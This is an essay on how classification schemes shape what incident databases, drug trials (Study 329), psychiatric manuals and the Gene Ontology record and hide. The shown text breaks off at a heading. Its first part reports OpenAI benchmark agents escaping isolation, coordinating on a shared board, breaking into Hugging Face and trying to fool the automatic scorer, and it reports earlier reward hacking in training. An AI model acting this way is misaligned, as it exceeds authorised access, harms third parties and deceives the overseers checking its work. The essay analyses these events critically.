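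Language models now do some of the labelling. AI Incident Database staff have built a classification tool, partly to keep up with the number of new incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 between May and July 2026. The staff also want to apply new taxonomies to old records. This could weaken lock-in by making an old scheme easier to replace, but a model can only relabel what the stored reports describe. For example, if journalists never asked whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule, relabelling their reports under a new taxonomy won't supply the answer.

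Other researchers have studied which reports belong to the same incident and how people respond to incidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links each new report to an incident already in the AIID. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classify the strategies people use to reduce the risk, which gives readers looking for remedies another starting point.

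### One break-in, seven records

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, examines the agents' messages and reasoning. It estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

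The AIID has one record of this, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. The OECD monitor has at least six. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) dates from 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The monitor added *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) a week later in response to news of a second victim, and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) in August in response to OpenAI's account of the message board. In September, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combined the break-in with a separate episode. The four-day limit on adding articles probably explains most of the duplication.

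These duplicates offer a rough check on how consistent the labels are. All six records list "robustness & digital security" as a principle at stake, and give the harm as economic or property damage and damage to reputation. For the second principle, four list safety and two list accountability, so two records picked at random would agree slightly less than half the time. The explanations vary more. The first record described the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) described it as harm to property and disruption. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dated the escape to 22 July, more than a week late. The check is only rough because the records drew on different articles, whereas a proper test of agreement would give several labellers the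 same ones.

Someone who counts break-ins by AI agents will get one from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and up to six from the OECD monitor. Within the AIID, a single record covers 53 occasions on which OpenAI agents reportedly posted users' images to outside hosts, while two breaches by Claude models during Anthropic's tests have separate records. A ranking of developers by number of incidents would therefore partly reflect how the editors divided the events.

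### Which kind of failure was it?

The table codes the break-in under three schemes. The OECD labels come from the OECD's monitor, and the other codings come from applying each scheme's criteria to the reports by OpenAI and METR.

| Scheme | How the break-in codes | Remedy this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor (harm) | Damage to property; "robustness & digital security" | Isolate the tests better and watch the network |
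| Goals, Methods and Failures (technical cause) | Goal: exploit software flaws. Method: language-model agents. Likely cause: impossible tasks, or training that rewarded cheating | Repair the tests, or change the training |
| METR's 44 cases (users' intentions) | Agents knowingly went beyond their task | Change the training and monitor the agents' reasoning |

There is good evidence that the test was faulty. In its technical report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%. But these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues explained that some tasks were impossible by accident, because it can be hard to tell whether a software flaw is exploitable.

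Impossible tasks explain why the agents wanted a way round the test, but not why they were willing to attack another company to find one. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded similar conduct. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, got hold of the hidden original, copied it and received full credit. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. An analyst could therefore defend any of the three labels, but the schemes differ in how many they can record. Goals, Methods and Failures can record several likely causes, while a search by type of harm finds only the security breach.

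The format of an AIID record also favours what is easiest to see from outside. In 2020 the AIID deliberately left its incidents untitled, because descriptions change and its corporate and non-profit members would struggle to agree on titles. Atherton and McGregor now want a title that states the harm in concrete terms. The title of Incident 1604 accordingly describes OpenAI models that "Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure". That description is accurate and undisputed, but it omits that the agents were trying to cheat.

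Accounts of the agents' motive also differ. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. For alignment research, an attempt to deceive whoever is checking the work is more worrying than a search for answers. The AI Incident Database's description of Incident 1604 mentions access to test solutions but not the scorer, and the 12 reports attached to it include neither METR's investigation nor OpenAI's technical report. Editors can still add them, whereas the OECD monitor's labels date from the day each record entered the system.

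OpenAI's response before the break-in comes closest to showing how a label can affect the way an incident is handled. On 27 June, a security alarm led responders to a test in which agents were passing messages through a shared service, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. When the service failed a week later, OpenAI treated the problem as a compromised system. It removed the agents' access, blocked the weak points and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to exchange messages. OpenAI later wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not seen the significance of the messages, and that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

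This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it is more comfortable for a company to blame a missing category than a bad decision. According to a New York Times article attached to Incident 1604 in the AI Incident Database, two employees had warned top executives months earlier and were ignored, so better categories might not have helped them.

OpenAI's public description of the event did change. OpenAI (2026) filed its first announcement under "Security" and called the event a security incident. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

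### What investigators look for

Accident researchers call this difficulty *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. In a 2009 paper of that name, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight manuals for accident investigators, looking at each one's theory of how accidents happen, the range of factors it covered and the steps of an investigation. Any such manual contains a theory, whether or not its writers spell it out. All eight used "complex linear" models, in which several lines of cause and effect combine to produce an accident. The factors were generally people, technology, organisation and information.

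They concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of their model, and that these causes typically become the list of things to fix. The break-in fits this conclusion well, but the study is weaker evidence than its title suggests. It compared manuals that all used the same type of model, so it could not show what investigators would have found with another type.

Some evidence suggests that such models can last. Sweden's nuclear industry had used the same investigation method since the 1990s when Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) surveyed the alternatives for its regulator in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*. Reiman and Rollenhagen observed that major accidents have proved safety models wrong, but only until someone explained the accident in hindsight as fitting an existing model. A database that files each new event under its old headings could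 preserve old models in the same way.

The step from cause to remedy is less reliable. Lundberg (2010), a follow-up study, started from evidence that investigators do not always fix what they find, and examined what else determines their recommendations. For example, OpenAI named impossible tasks as one of three conditions behind the incident, along with the models' persistence and the messages between them. Its plan of action covers security, monitoring, alignment training and incident response, but includes no commitment to find and remove impossible tasks. OpenAI may have judged that a few broken tasks are unavoidable at such a scale, and that models should behave well when they meet one.

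### Why count at all

Supporters of common definitions counter, with good reason, that without them nobody could count incidents or compare one country's with another's. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page argues that reporting must be consistent worldwide if policymakers and operators are to learn from it. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and officials deliberated over the definitions for more than 18 months. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* adds 29 criteria for describing an incident and lets countries adapt their responses to their own laws. Having records in one format has let the OECD sort media reports into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety, and track which are gaining or losing attention.

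The reply is right about trends in reported harm, which unsorted news articles could not show. But counts are comparable only if people agree on what makes a single event, as well as on vocabulary. UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology* reports that two people who had worked on the AIID, Kevin Paeth and Sean McGregor, helped draft the OECD's definitions. Even so, one of the two databases has a single record for a break-in that the other lists as six.

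Incidents can also be counted by a test other than harm. OpenAI is now writing rules for when staff must escalate an AI's behaviour, with triggers that include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. On 12 May, two months before the break-in, an agent that could not find a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. The note harmed nobody, so on its own it would not be an incident in either public database, but it would meet OpenAI's new criterion.

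## A drug trial that coded suicidal behaviour as emotional lability

Drug companies were turning written accounts of harm into codes long before AI incident databases existed. In one case, outsiders later obtained the original wording and coded it again, so we can see what the first coding did. Study 329 was a trial of two antidepressants, paroxetine and imipramine, in adolescents with major depression. It was funded by SmithKline Beecham, which made paroxetine and later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in this age group. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the company's data in *Restoring Study 329* and concluded that paroxetine was neither well tolerated nor effective in this trial.

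Between 1994 and 1997, 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18. A random list assigned 93 of them to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine and 87 to placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors were supposed to know which. After the main phase of eight weeks, patients either tapered off their pills over one to two and a half weeks or entered a six-month continuation phase.

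The coding of harms affects the 2001 paper's claim that paroxetine was safe, but played no part in the separate dispute over whether it worked. On a depression scale that runs from 0 to 52, average scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The trial's protocol, the plan written in advance, had set 4 points as a difference large enough to matter. Le Noury and colleagues got the same efficacy figures as the company. The 2001 paper reached its favourable conclusion on efficacy by adding four outcomes that were not in the protocol, and these were the only ones it reported as significant.

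### From a doctor's note to a published table

At each visit the doctor asked an open question, such as whether the patient had felt different in any way since starting treatment. The doctor described any problem on a case report form, rated its severity and judged whether the drug had caused it. Researchers call these descriptions "verbatim terms", although the words are usually the doctor's rather than the patient's.

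Company staff copied the verbatim terms into a listing at the back of the study report. Coders then gave each one a "preferred term" from an adverse-event dictionary, a fixed list of names for harms, so that different descriptions of the same problem would be counted together. The protocol did not specify which dictionary to use, and the company used its own, the adverse drug events coding system (ADECS), which it had adapted from the American drug regulator's list.

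Some of these translations added a diagnosis. The coders turned "sore throat" into "pharyngitis", an inflamed throat, which is classed as a respiratory problem. But Le Noury and colleagues pointed out that in someone taking a drug like paroxetine, a sore throat can come from abnormal muscle contractions, which are a disorder of the nervous system. Other translations removed information. The coders turned aggression into "hostility", and suicidal thoughts and attempts into "emotional lability", which normally suggests rapid changes of mood.

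Study 329's coders did not invent the use of "emotional lability" for suicidal behaviour. GSK's *Appendix VII*, a collection of case histories from other paroxetine trials, includes a patient from 1993 whose "suicidal gesture" has the preferred term "emotional lability". An older company table, in the *Integrated Summary of Safety* (1989) posted by the law firm Wisner Baum, lists emotional lability under "nervous system", next to dizziness and insomnia.

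The next step was to group the events by body system. The company's report on Study 329 listed headaches under "body as a whole". The 2001 paper moved them to "nervous system", alongside dizziness and all the psychiatric events. Headaches and dizziness are common whatever people take, and they made up 50 of the 65 nervous-system events on placebo and 54 of the 115 on paroxetine. Including them meant that patients on paroxetine had less than twice as many nervous-system events as those on placebo, rather than about four times as many (61 against 15).

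Finally, the 2001 paper's table included only problems that affected at least 5% of a group, which means at least five patients in a group of 93. If ten patients became agitated and the coders recorded four as "agitation", three as "anxiety" and three as "nervousness", the table would omit all ten, an effect Le Noury and colleagues call dilution.

According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of the paper with limited input from the named authors. The writer worked from a summary of the drug company's report rather than from the doctors' notes.

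### Five patients, then eleven

The reanalysis gives three counts of patients who had suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves:

| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report, main phase | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues, main phase and taper | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The dictionary cannot explain two of the six patients who make up the difference between five and eleven. The 2001 paper reported two fewer patients than the company's report, although both used ADECS.

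At least two changes account for the other four patients. Le Noury and colleagues reread the wording of individual cases, and they also included the taper period, which the company had treated as part of the continuation phase. One patient attempted suicide three days after stopping paroxetine, and the company had classed this as a withdrawal from the continuation phase. Le Noury and colleagues do not report how many of the four patients each change added. They do identify three cases that others might reasonably code differently, but not which treatment those patients received. Even if all three took paroxetine and none should count, eight patients would remain.

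The coding dictionary mainly explains why the events were called emotional lability. Patients on paroxetine had roughly five times the placebo rate of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in both the first count and the last, so the warning sign was already in the 2001 figures. But a doctor who skimmed the table would see a difference in emotional lability, which sounds like an ordinary feature of teenage depression. The paper's text did indicate that the five cases involved suicidal thoughts or behaviour, so the label was more likely to mislead readers who relied on the table than those who read the whole paper. The paper still called the drug well tolerated, although its authors knew what the label covered.

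The total numbers of harms are also hard to compare. Le Noury and colleagues compare 338 adverse events on paroxetine in the company's report with 265 in the 2001 paper and 481 in their own recoding. However, the company's figures in their table add up to 459, because the printed total leaves out 121 events in the row for "other". Their own total also includes events from the taper period, 47 by their count, which the company's may not. The new dictionary may therefore have added hardly any events, as one would expect, since a dictionary only renames them.

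Poor copying did lose some events, and no choice of dictionary could have recovered them from the company's listing. The reanalysts checked the case report forms of 93 patients, about a third of the total, chosen because they had withdrawn from the trial or become suicidal. They found 50 events that nobody had copied into the listing. Of these, 23 were in patients on paroxetine, and 12 of those 23 were psychiatric.

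A rough comparison shows how much the grouping mattered. Le Noury and colleagues used MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators and GSK itself now use, which separates psychiatric events from neurological ones. They found 103 psychiatric events on paroxetine and 24 on placebo, a ratio of about 4.3. Removing headaches and dizziness from the 2001 paper's own nervous-system group gives a ratio of about 4.1. The two sets of events are not identical, but regrouping alone, without changing any preferred terms, seems to reveal most of the hidden difference.

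The schema explains why suicidal behaviour had a mild name and why the psychiatric events were hard to see, but it was people who moved the headaches, applied the 5% threshold and counted two fewer suicidal patients than the company had. They also relied on doctors' opinions about cause. Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo, but the 2001 paper reported that the doctors blamed paroxetine in only one case. These opinions were unreliable. One doctor, who knew that the patient was on placebo, judged a suicidal event "definitely related to treatment" because the treatment had not worked.

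### The company's search and the authors' defence

GSK had to go back to the original wording to find suicidal events. *Efficacy and Treatment-Emergent Suicidality With Paroxetine* (2011) reports that in late 2002 GSK began searching six trials in children and adolescents for suicidal thoughts and behaviour. In a reply describing a matching search of its data on healthy volunteers, GSK explained that an event could qualify if it had the preferred term "emotional lability" and a verbatim term containing a string such as "attempt", "cut" or "drown". The second condition was needed because the code grouped suicidal acts with milder events, and GSK could apply it only because it had kept the doctors' words.

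In 2003, British and American regulators advised doctors not to prescribe paroxetine to under-18s. The label "emotional lability" therefore hid the danger only temporarily, and on this evidence its effect was closer to a delay than to lock-in.

GSK and several of the original authors rejected the charge of misreporting. In 2013 the company wrote that the 2001 paper "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and denied that it was false, fraudulent or misleading. Nine of the authors sent out a letter of strong disagreement shortly before the reanalysis appeared, which Mad in America's *Study 329* reproduces. Ten then signed a formal reply, Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016), *Response from the authors of the original Study 329*. According to a summary by their critics, Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016), in *Study 329*, the original authors alleged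 that the reanalysts were biased, had not rated harms blind and had relabelled emotional lability as suicidality. They also cited another study that found no significant difference in suicidality between paroxetine and placebo.

Jureidini and colleagues replied that both coders had worked without knowing which drug each patient took, and that the relabelling had happened in the original coding, when the company's coders used "emotional lability" for what doctors had described as suicidal thoughts and acts. They added that the study cited against them had relied on the 2001 figures. This answers the point about relabelling, but the worry about bias has some basis. One of the reanalysts was an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and another had done paid work for a law firm in a case over Study 329. They declared both interests, but published no numerical measure of how often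 their coders agreed.

The 2001 paper is still on sale. The journal's editors have declined to retract it, partly because the unfavourable results are in one of its tables. Demasi reports in *Study 329 lawsuit collapses* that a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought to force a retraction. According to Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*, the lawyer behind that lawsuit now wants the publisher to attach a corrective notice.

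### Keeping the original wording

Le Noury and colleagues could recode the trial because GSK's listing of adverse events, available on its website, had the doctor's words beside the preferred term. The listing gave them 1,363 events across the three groups. GSK let the team view the full case report forms, about 77,000 pages, only through a remote desktop, one page at a time, and examining a third of them took about a thousand hours. That work added 50 events that had not been copied into the listing. The copying errors could not have been found without the forms, but most of the recoding needed only the listing's column of short phrases written by the doctors.

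A database of failed research needs the same column for the original wording. Suppose a researcher abandons a training method and writes, "Reward went flat at step 4,000, and we ran out of compute before trying a lower learning rate." A curator chooses "did not converge" from a list, and the yearly summary counts the record under "unstable methods". The code alone doesn't distinguish this record from one for a method that can never converge. If the database also keeps the researcher's sentence, someone who later doubts the category can find every project that stopped for lack of compute and recode it.

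The wording also has to exist for records that seem unimportant when first coded. In Study 329 the company wrote narratives for patients whose adverse events were serious or made them withdraw, but not for those it listed as leaving for "lack of efficacy". Some of those entries were doubtful, since doctors at four centres gave this reason for six placebo patients whose depression scores counted as a good response. Apart from one overdose, the company's table of main-phase withdrawals listed nobody as leaving because of suicidal behaviour. The reanalysts found eight such patients, five of them on paroxetine.

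The new coding also depended on judgement calls. MedDRA allows coders to classify dizziness as either cardiovascular or neurological, and Le Noury and colleagues put all of it under cardiovascular because high doses of imipramine often lower blood pressure. This is probably the main reason the number of cardiovascular events on paroxetine rose from 7 in the company's report to 44 in theirs. They acknowledged that some of the dizziness, especially in patients coming off paroxetine, might be neurological. They published their spreadsheets with the verbatim terms, so anyone who disagrees can move the dizziness back to neurological.

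## Psychiatry's diagnostic manual and the framework meant to replace it

Doctors sorted the patients in Study 329 by diagnosis before anyone coded a side effect. To enter the trial, an adolescent had to have major depression as defined in the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes. Researchers knew that the manual's categories were provisional, yet for decades they had great difficulty getting funding for work that didn't use them. The fullest account of this comes from Steven Hyman, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the world's largest funder of mental health research, from 1996 to 2001.

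### Why psychiatrists wanted fixed categories

The first two editions of the DSM were slim and gave little guidance on how to reach a diagnosis. In the 1970s schizophrenia appeared to be twice as common in the United States as in Britain. *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Hyman, 2010) explains that American doctors were counting short illnesses that British doctors left out. DSM-III, published in 1980, gave each disorder a checklist of criteria that had been tested for reliability, meaning how often two clinicians give the same patient the same diagnosis. Schizophrenia now required six months of continuous illness, and the gap disappeared. Some of the American patients turned out to have bipolar disorder and could now try lithium, which works against bipolar disorder but not against schizophrenia.

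Reliability is different from validity, which in Hyman's sense means that a diagnosis picks out a condition with its own cause or mechanism. Nobody had evidence that six months was the right cutoff for schizophrenia, and the ICD's tenth edition requires only one. A diagnosis of major depression requires five symptoms from a list of nine, so two patients with it may share only one. The DSM and ICD criteria were often meant to describe the same patients, but small differences in wording led them to pick out different people. In one comparison, the two manuals' criteria agreed 83% of the time for a depressive episode and only 35% for post-traumatic stress disorder.

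Hyman did not think the major categories were arbitrary. Doctors in different countries and centuries have described much the same conditions, and the brother or sister of someone with autism had about 25 times the usual risk of it. But he objected to the categories' boundaries. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, for example, often occur in the same family and share some of their genetic risk.

### How a provisional list became compulsory

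By the 1990s several institutions had come to rely on the list. NIMH grant reviewers almost always required DSM criteria, and journal editors and referees generally did too. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated the criteria as the scientific consensus on what a drug could be approved to treat. Reviewers often judged even animal studies by how closely the animals' behaviour resembled a DSM disorder. Each institution had a sensible reason, since shared definitions make studies comparable, but a researcher who wanted to group patients differently had to get past all of them. Hyman called the result an "epistemic prison" and wrote that DSM diagnoses "controlled the research questions they could ask, and perhaps, even imagine".

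His clearest example is the cognitive symptoms of schizophrenia. Many patients have trouble with working memory, which keeps them disabled even after drugs have reduced their hallucinations. By the late 1990s scientists had useful leads for treating this, but DSM-IV, the manual's fourth edition, did not mention cognitive symptoms in its account of schizophrenia. The FDA held that it could not, on its own authority, recognise them as a target for new drugs. It took a series of special meetings among NIMH, the FDA, universities and drug companies to get round this.

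In genetics, the DSM limited the data that researchers collected. In the 1990s NIMH funded linkage studies, which look for stretches of DNA shared by relatives with the same illness. Many of the research groups could afford to collect only enough information to establish a DSM diagnosis. When the results came back negative, they had little other information with which to regroup their patients, whereas the critics of Study 329 could go back to the doctors' own words. Hyman conceded that the linkage methods of the time were inadequate anyway, so these studies might have failed even with better categories.

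The manual also affected what researchers could count. A rule in DSM-III barred clinicians from diagnosing a disorder that was "due to another disorder", which reduced the number of patients with several diagnoses. Clinicians often couldn't tell which disorder came first, and the 1987 revision dropped the rule. It then became clear how often the disorders overlapped. Hyman took this overlap as a sign that DSM-III had split closely related conditions too finely. If he was right, the rule had been hiding evidence against the manual's categories. Drug trials continued to enrol mainly patients with a single "pure" diagnosis. A later trial with more typical patients found that treatments for major depression worked less well in the many who also had symptoms such as anxiety.

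Hyman wrote as an insider and gave no figures for how many applications the committees rejected. Cuthbert and Morris (2021), in *Evolving Concepts of the Schizophrenia Spectrum*, also describe a "de facto requirement" to use DSM or ICD categories, and say that applications taking other approaches failed because of it. They helped run the programme that NIMH set up in response, so they had an interest in describing the old system as restrictive. But Hyman was criticising grants he had approved himself, and he was on the task force revising the DSM when he wrote.

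Hyman also reported that most investigators, outside their own projects, understood the DSM to be a stopgap. The categories could be locked in without anyone believing in them, because an applicant who doubted them still had to satisfy a committee, and the committee could point to the journals and the FDA. The manual warned that the field was still evolving, but this made little difference, and Hyman doubted that many users read the warning. Revision was difficult too, because new criteria would make old prevalence figures and drug trials harder to compare with new ones. Most of the evidence for any new boundary would also have to come from studies that had recruited patients using the old ones.

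An alignment database could acquire the same kind of authority without any change to its fields. If a funder required every applicant to choose one of the Shallow Review's 13 problems, applicants would have to follow the list even if the Shallow Review still called it "noncanonical".

### A grid of functions

NIMH launched the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) in 2009 to give researchers a starting point other than diagnosis. Over 200 scientists helped develop it, partly through workshops between 2010 and 2012. RDoC is a grid, usually called the matrix, whose rows are functions that everyone has to some degree. They are grouped into six domains: responses to threat and loss (negative valence), responses to reward (positive valence), cognition, social processes, arousal, and movement. Each domain contains narrower constructs, such as working memory. The columns, called units of analysis, are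 ways of studying a construct. *Six Years of Research*, a review of early RDoC work, lists seven: genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology, behaviour and self-report.

A researcher using the matrix might recruit people with psychotic symptoms, whatever their diagnosis, and test their memory and attention. *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of this kind. On cognitive measures, 28% of the patients with schizophrenia did not differ significantly from healthy people, while 46% of those with psychotic bipolar disorder were moderately or severely impaired. A conventional study comparing the average schizophrenia patient to the average healthy person would have missed both groups.

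Most psychiatrists heard of RDoC through a dispute over the DSM. A few weeks before DSM-5 came out in 2013, NIMH's director, Thomas Insel, announced that the institute would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!* quoted the phrase as a rejection of the manual. Insel's statement, reproduced in The Health Care Blog's *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), compared the DSM to classifying diseases by the nature of a patient's chest pain. David Kupfer, who led the work on DSM-5, replied in Psychiatric News' *David Kupfer, M.D., Responds to Criticism of DSM-5 by NIMH Director* (2013) that the manual was still the strongest system available.

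Insel had no substitute ready. In his post, as quoted by Mad in America, he admitted that nobody could yet design a system based on biomarkers or cognitive performance "because we lack the data". On 14 May, he and the APA's president-elect issued a joint statement about their shared interests, reprinted in Dx Revision Watch's *NIMH Director issues joint statement with APA President-elect* (2013).

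### What changed in funding

NIMH's practice changed less than Insel's announcement suggested. According to Morris and colleagues, who include several of RDoC's leaders, the institute "never stopped funding" research on existing diagnoses. It also published 17 calls for RDoC proposals, and the resulting grants had produced over a thousand papers by 2022. NIMH's *RDoC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* tells applicants that they may still use DSM categories, but that those whose project centres on a DSM disorder should explain how they will deal with differences between patients with that diagnosis. Under the system Hyman described, people instead had to justify leaving the categories out.

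Perlis (2025), in *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, tried to measure the effect. He collected 8,897 grants that NIMH first funded between 2003 and 2023, worth $17.7 billion in 2023 dollars. He used a language model to score, from each title and abstract, how far the project addressed each RDoC domain and how far it was "transdiagnostic", meaning its aims covered several diagnoses. About 20% of the grants were transdiagnostic, and their share grew by about 1.1 percentage points a year, faster than the share for any RDoC domain. Perlis concluded that NIMH's emphasis on RDoC had worked as intended.

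The figures show a shift in what NIMH funded, but they are weak evidence that RDoC caused it. Perlis reports one average growth rate for a period that starts six years before RDoC, so his result does not show whether growth sped up after 2009. He could see only successful applications, so he could not tell whether applicants or reviewers had changed. He also left out some of the specialised grant types that NIMH may use for targeted calls. The domain scores are even harder to interpret, because a 2003 project on fear would count towards negative valence even though RDoC did not yet exist.

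Transdiagnostic grants led to about 2.4 more publications than other grants, against an average of about 11 per grant. Their odds of leading to a patent were about 63% lower after adjustment for funding and other factors, although fewer than 3% of all the grants led to one. Neither publications nor patents measure whether patients received better diagnoses.

More telling evidence of lock-in comes from Morris and colleagues, who wrote 13 years after RDoC began that the research literature still consisted largely of studies of single diagnoses. NIMH had stopped insisting on the categories, but most researchers kept using them. Habit may explain part of this. Clinics also still diagnose by the DSM, and doctors can use a finding about major depression more easily than one about negative valence.

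### One framing for another

Critics objected that RDoC favoured biological explanations from the start. The 2010 article by Insel and others that introduced RDoC to many psychiatrists, quoted in Psychiatry at the Margins' *RDoC more than a decade later*, said the framework "conceptualizes mental illnesses as brain disorders" and focused mainly on neural circuits. Five of the RDoC matrix's seven columns are biological, while poverty and family life have neither a row nor a column. One critic, quoted by Morris and colleagues, pointed out that "one cannot study in rats the belief that one is worthless". A researcher who thinks such beliefs explain depression can enter them under self-report, but the matrix has no place for the claim that they matter more than circuits do.

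RDoC's designers replied that the framework does not confine research to what people share with animals. They said they had chosen "units of analysis" over "levels" to avoid implying that biology underlies everything else, though the 2010 article had used "levels". By 2022 they were giving development and environment the same prominence as the domains and units. They also conceded that the matrix risked becoming part of "another prescriptive system", and advised researchers to treat its contents as examples. NIMH's *About RDoC* now says that the matrix was never meant to be complete or fixed, and that RDoC is not intended to replace current diagnostic systems.

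This reply settles what the framework permits, but applicants also respond to what they think a funder wants. In the 2013 New York Times article *Psychiatry's Guide Is Out of Touch With Science, Experts Say*, Insel said he aimed to refocus psychiatric research on biology, genetics and neuroscience. Morris and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that some researchers adopt RDoC only to improve their chances of a grant, but were reassured by European funders' support for similar work. This support is good evidence that the approach appeals to people who don't depend on NIMH, but it doesn't show how many American applicants would have chosen it without the money.

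The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) starts from statistics instead. Its consortium analyses which symptoms tend to occur together, then groups them into syndromes and broader spectra, such as one that covers both depression and anxiety. HiTOP is based on the assumptions that people differ mainly by degree and that symptoms which occur together belong together. Hyman's comparison with biology shows the risk in the second assumption. Insects, birds and bats all have wings but evolved them separately, so classifying animals by wings would group them wrongly. HiTOP also depends on what researchers chose to measure, since analysis can't find patterns in symptoms nobody asked about.

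### The next manual

The APA announced its own reform in January 2026. Psychiatric Times' *A New and Improved DSM?* (2026) reports that the next manual will cover four domains: a patient's circumstances, diagnoses, biological factors, and features such as anxiety that cut across diagnoses. The familiar categories will therefore remain. An editor's commentary, Psychiatric Times' *Updating the DSM* (2026), notes a resemblance to DSM-IV, which recorded medical conditions and social stresses separately, a practice DSM-5 dropped.

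The APA has set no strict timetable, according to KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026), but it wants the manual to be a "living document" that it can update online. Past revisions came about every 15 years, while the Shallow Review reorganises its categories between annual editions. Hyman reported in 2010 that the APA had already committed to making the coming fifth edition a living document, so that new scales would not have to wait a decade for the next edition. The APA could update the digital version of the fifth edition, but many clinicians kept using the printed book.

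## The Gene Ontology: categories read mainly by software

The Gene Ontology (GO) is a shared vocabulary for what genes do. Its editors revise it online all the time, and the APA now wants the same for psychiatry's classification. Three databases, covering flies, mice and yeast, set up GO around 1998 as a common system, because databases had until then described gene functions in their own terms. GO is used mainly by programs that look up hundreds of genes at once, whereas doctors read the DSM themselves.

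### Terms, annotations and curators

*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms in three branches. A molecular function is something a gene's product does by itself, usually through direct contact with other molecules, such as binding to DNA. A biological process is a larger task that usually takes several products, such as copying the cell's DNA. A cellular component is a place where a product works, such as the nucleus.

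Relations connect the terms. For example, "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" is a subtype of "transcription regulator activity", and a step in a pathway is part of that pathway. A gene labeled with a specific term also counts under all the broader terms above it.

An annotation links a gene product to a term and gives the evidence for the link. Curators, biologists trained in data science, read published experiments, choose the terms and attach evidence codes. "Inferred from direct assay" means someone observed the activity in an experiment, while "inferred from electronic annotation" means software assigned the term and no curator reviewed it. By July 2025, GO held about 1.1 million annotations with experimental support, from more than 185,000 papers.

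### From a list of genes to a claim

Modern experiments can measure every gene in a tissue at once, and they often produce a list of several hundred whose activity has changed. Enrichment analysis is the standard way to interpret such a list. For each GO term, a program checks whether the term applies to more genes on the list than chance would explain.

Suppose an invented organism has 21 genes, and an infection changes the activity of six of them. Nobody has annotated the gene that changed most, so the program drops it. That leaves 20 genes, five of them on the list. The term "immune response" applies to five of the 20 genes and to four of the five on the list. By chance alone, a list of this length would contain 1.25 such genes on average. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability of getting four or more is:

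P = [C(5,4) × C(15,1) + C(5,5)] / C(20,5) = (75 + 1) / 15,504 ≈ 0.005

This is well below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the program reports that the infection affects the immune response. (A real program tests thousands of terms and has to correct for the number of tests.)

If curators had not yet linked two of those four genes to the term, it would apply to only three of the 20 genes, two of them on the list. The probability of getting two or more would be 2,176 / 15,504, or about 0.14, and the program would report nothing, even though the cells had behaved the same way. If GO had no term for immune responses, the program could not report one however many papers the curators had read. The gene that changed most does not affect any of these results.

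Real genes drop out in the same way. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* (2025) found 611 protein-coding genes with no GO annotations, while one well-known growth factor had more than 1,000 annotations.

In this example, the annotations are uneven and the schema lacks a term. Curators can add the missing annotations by reading more papers, but only a change to the ontology can supply the missing term.

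### Uneven contents

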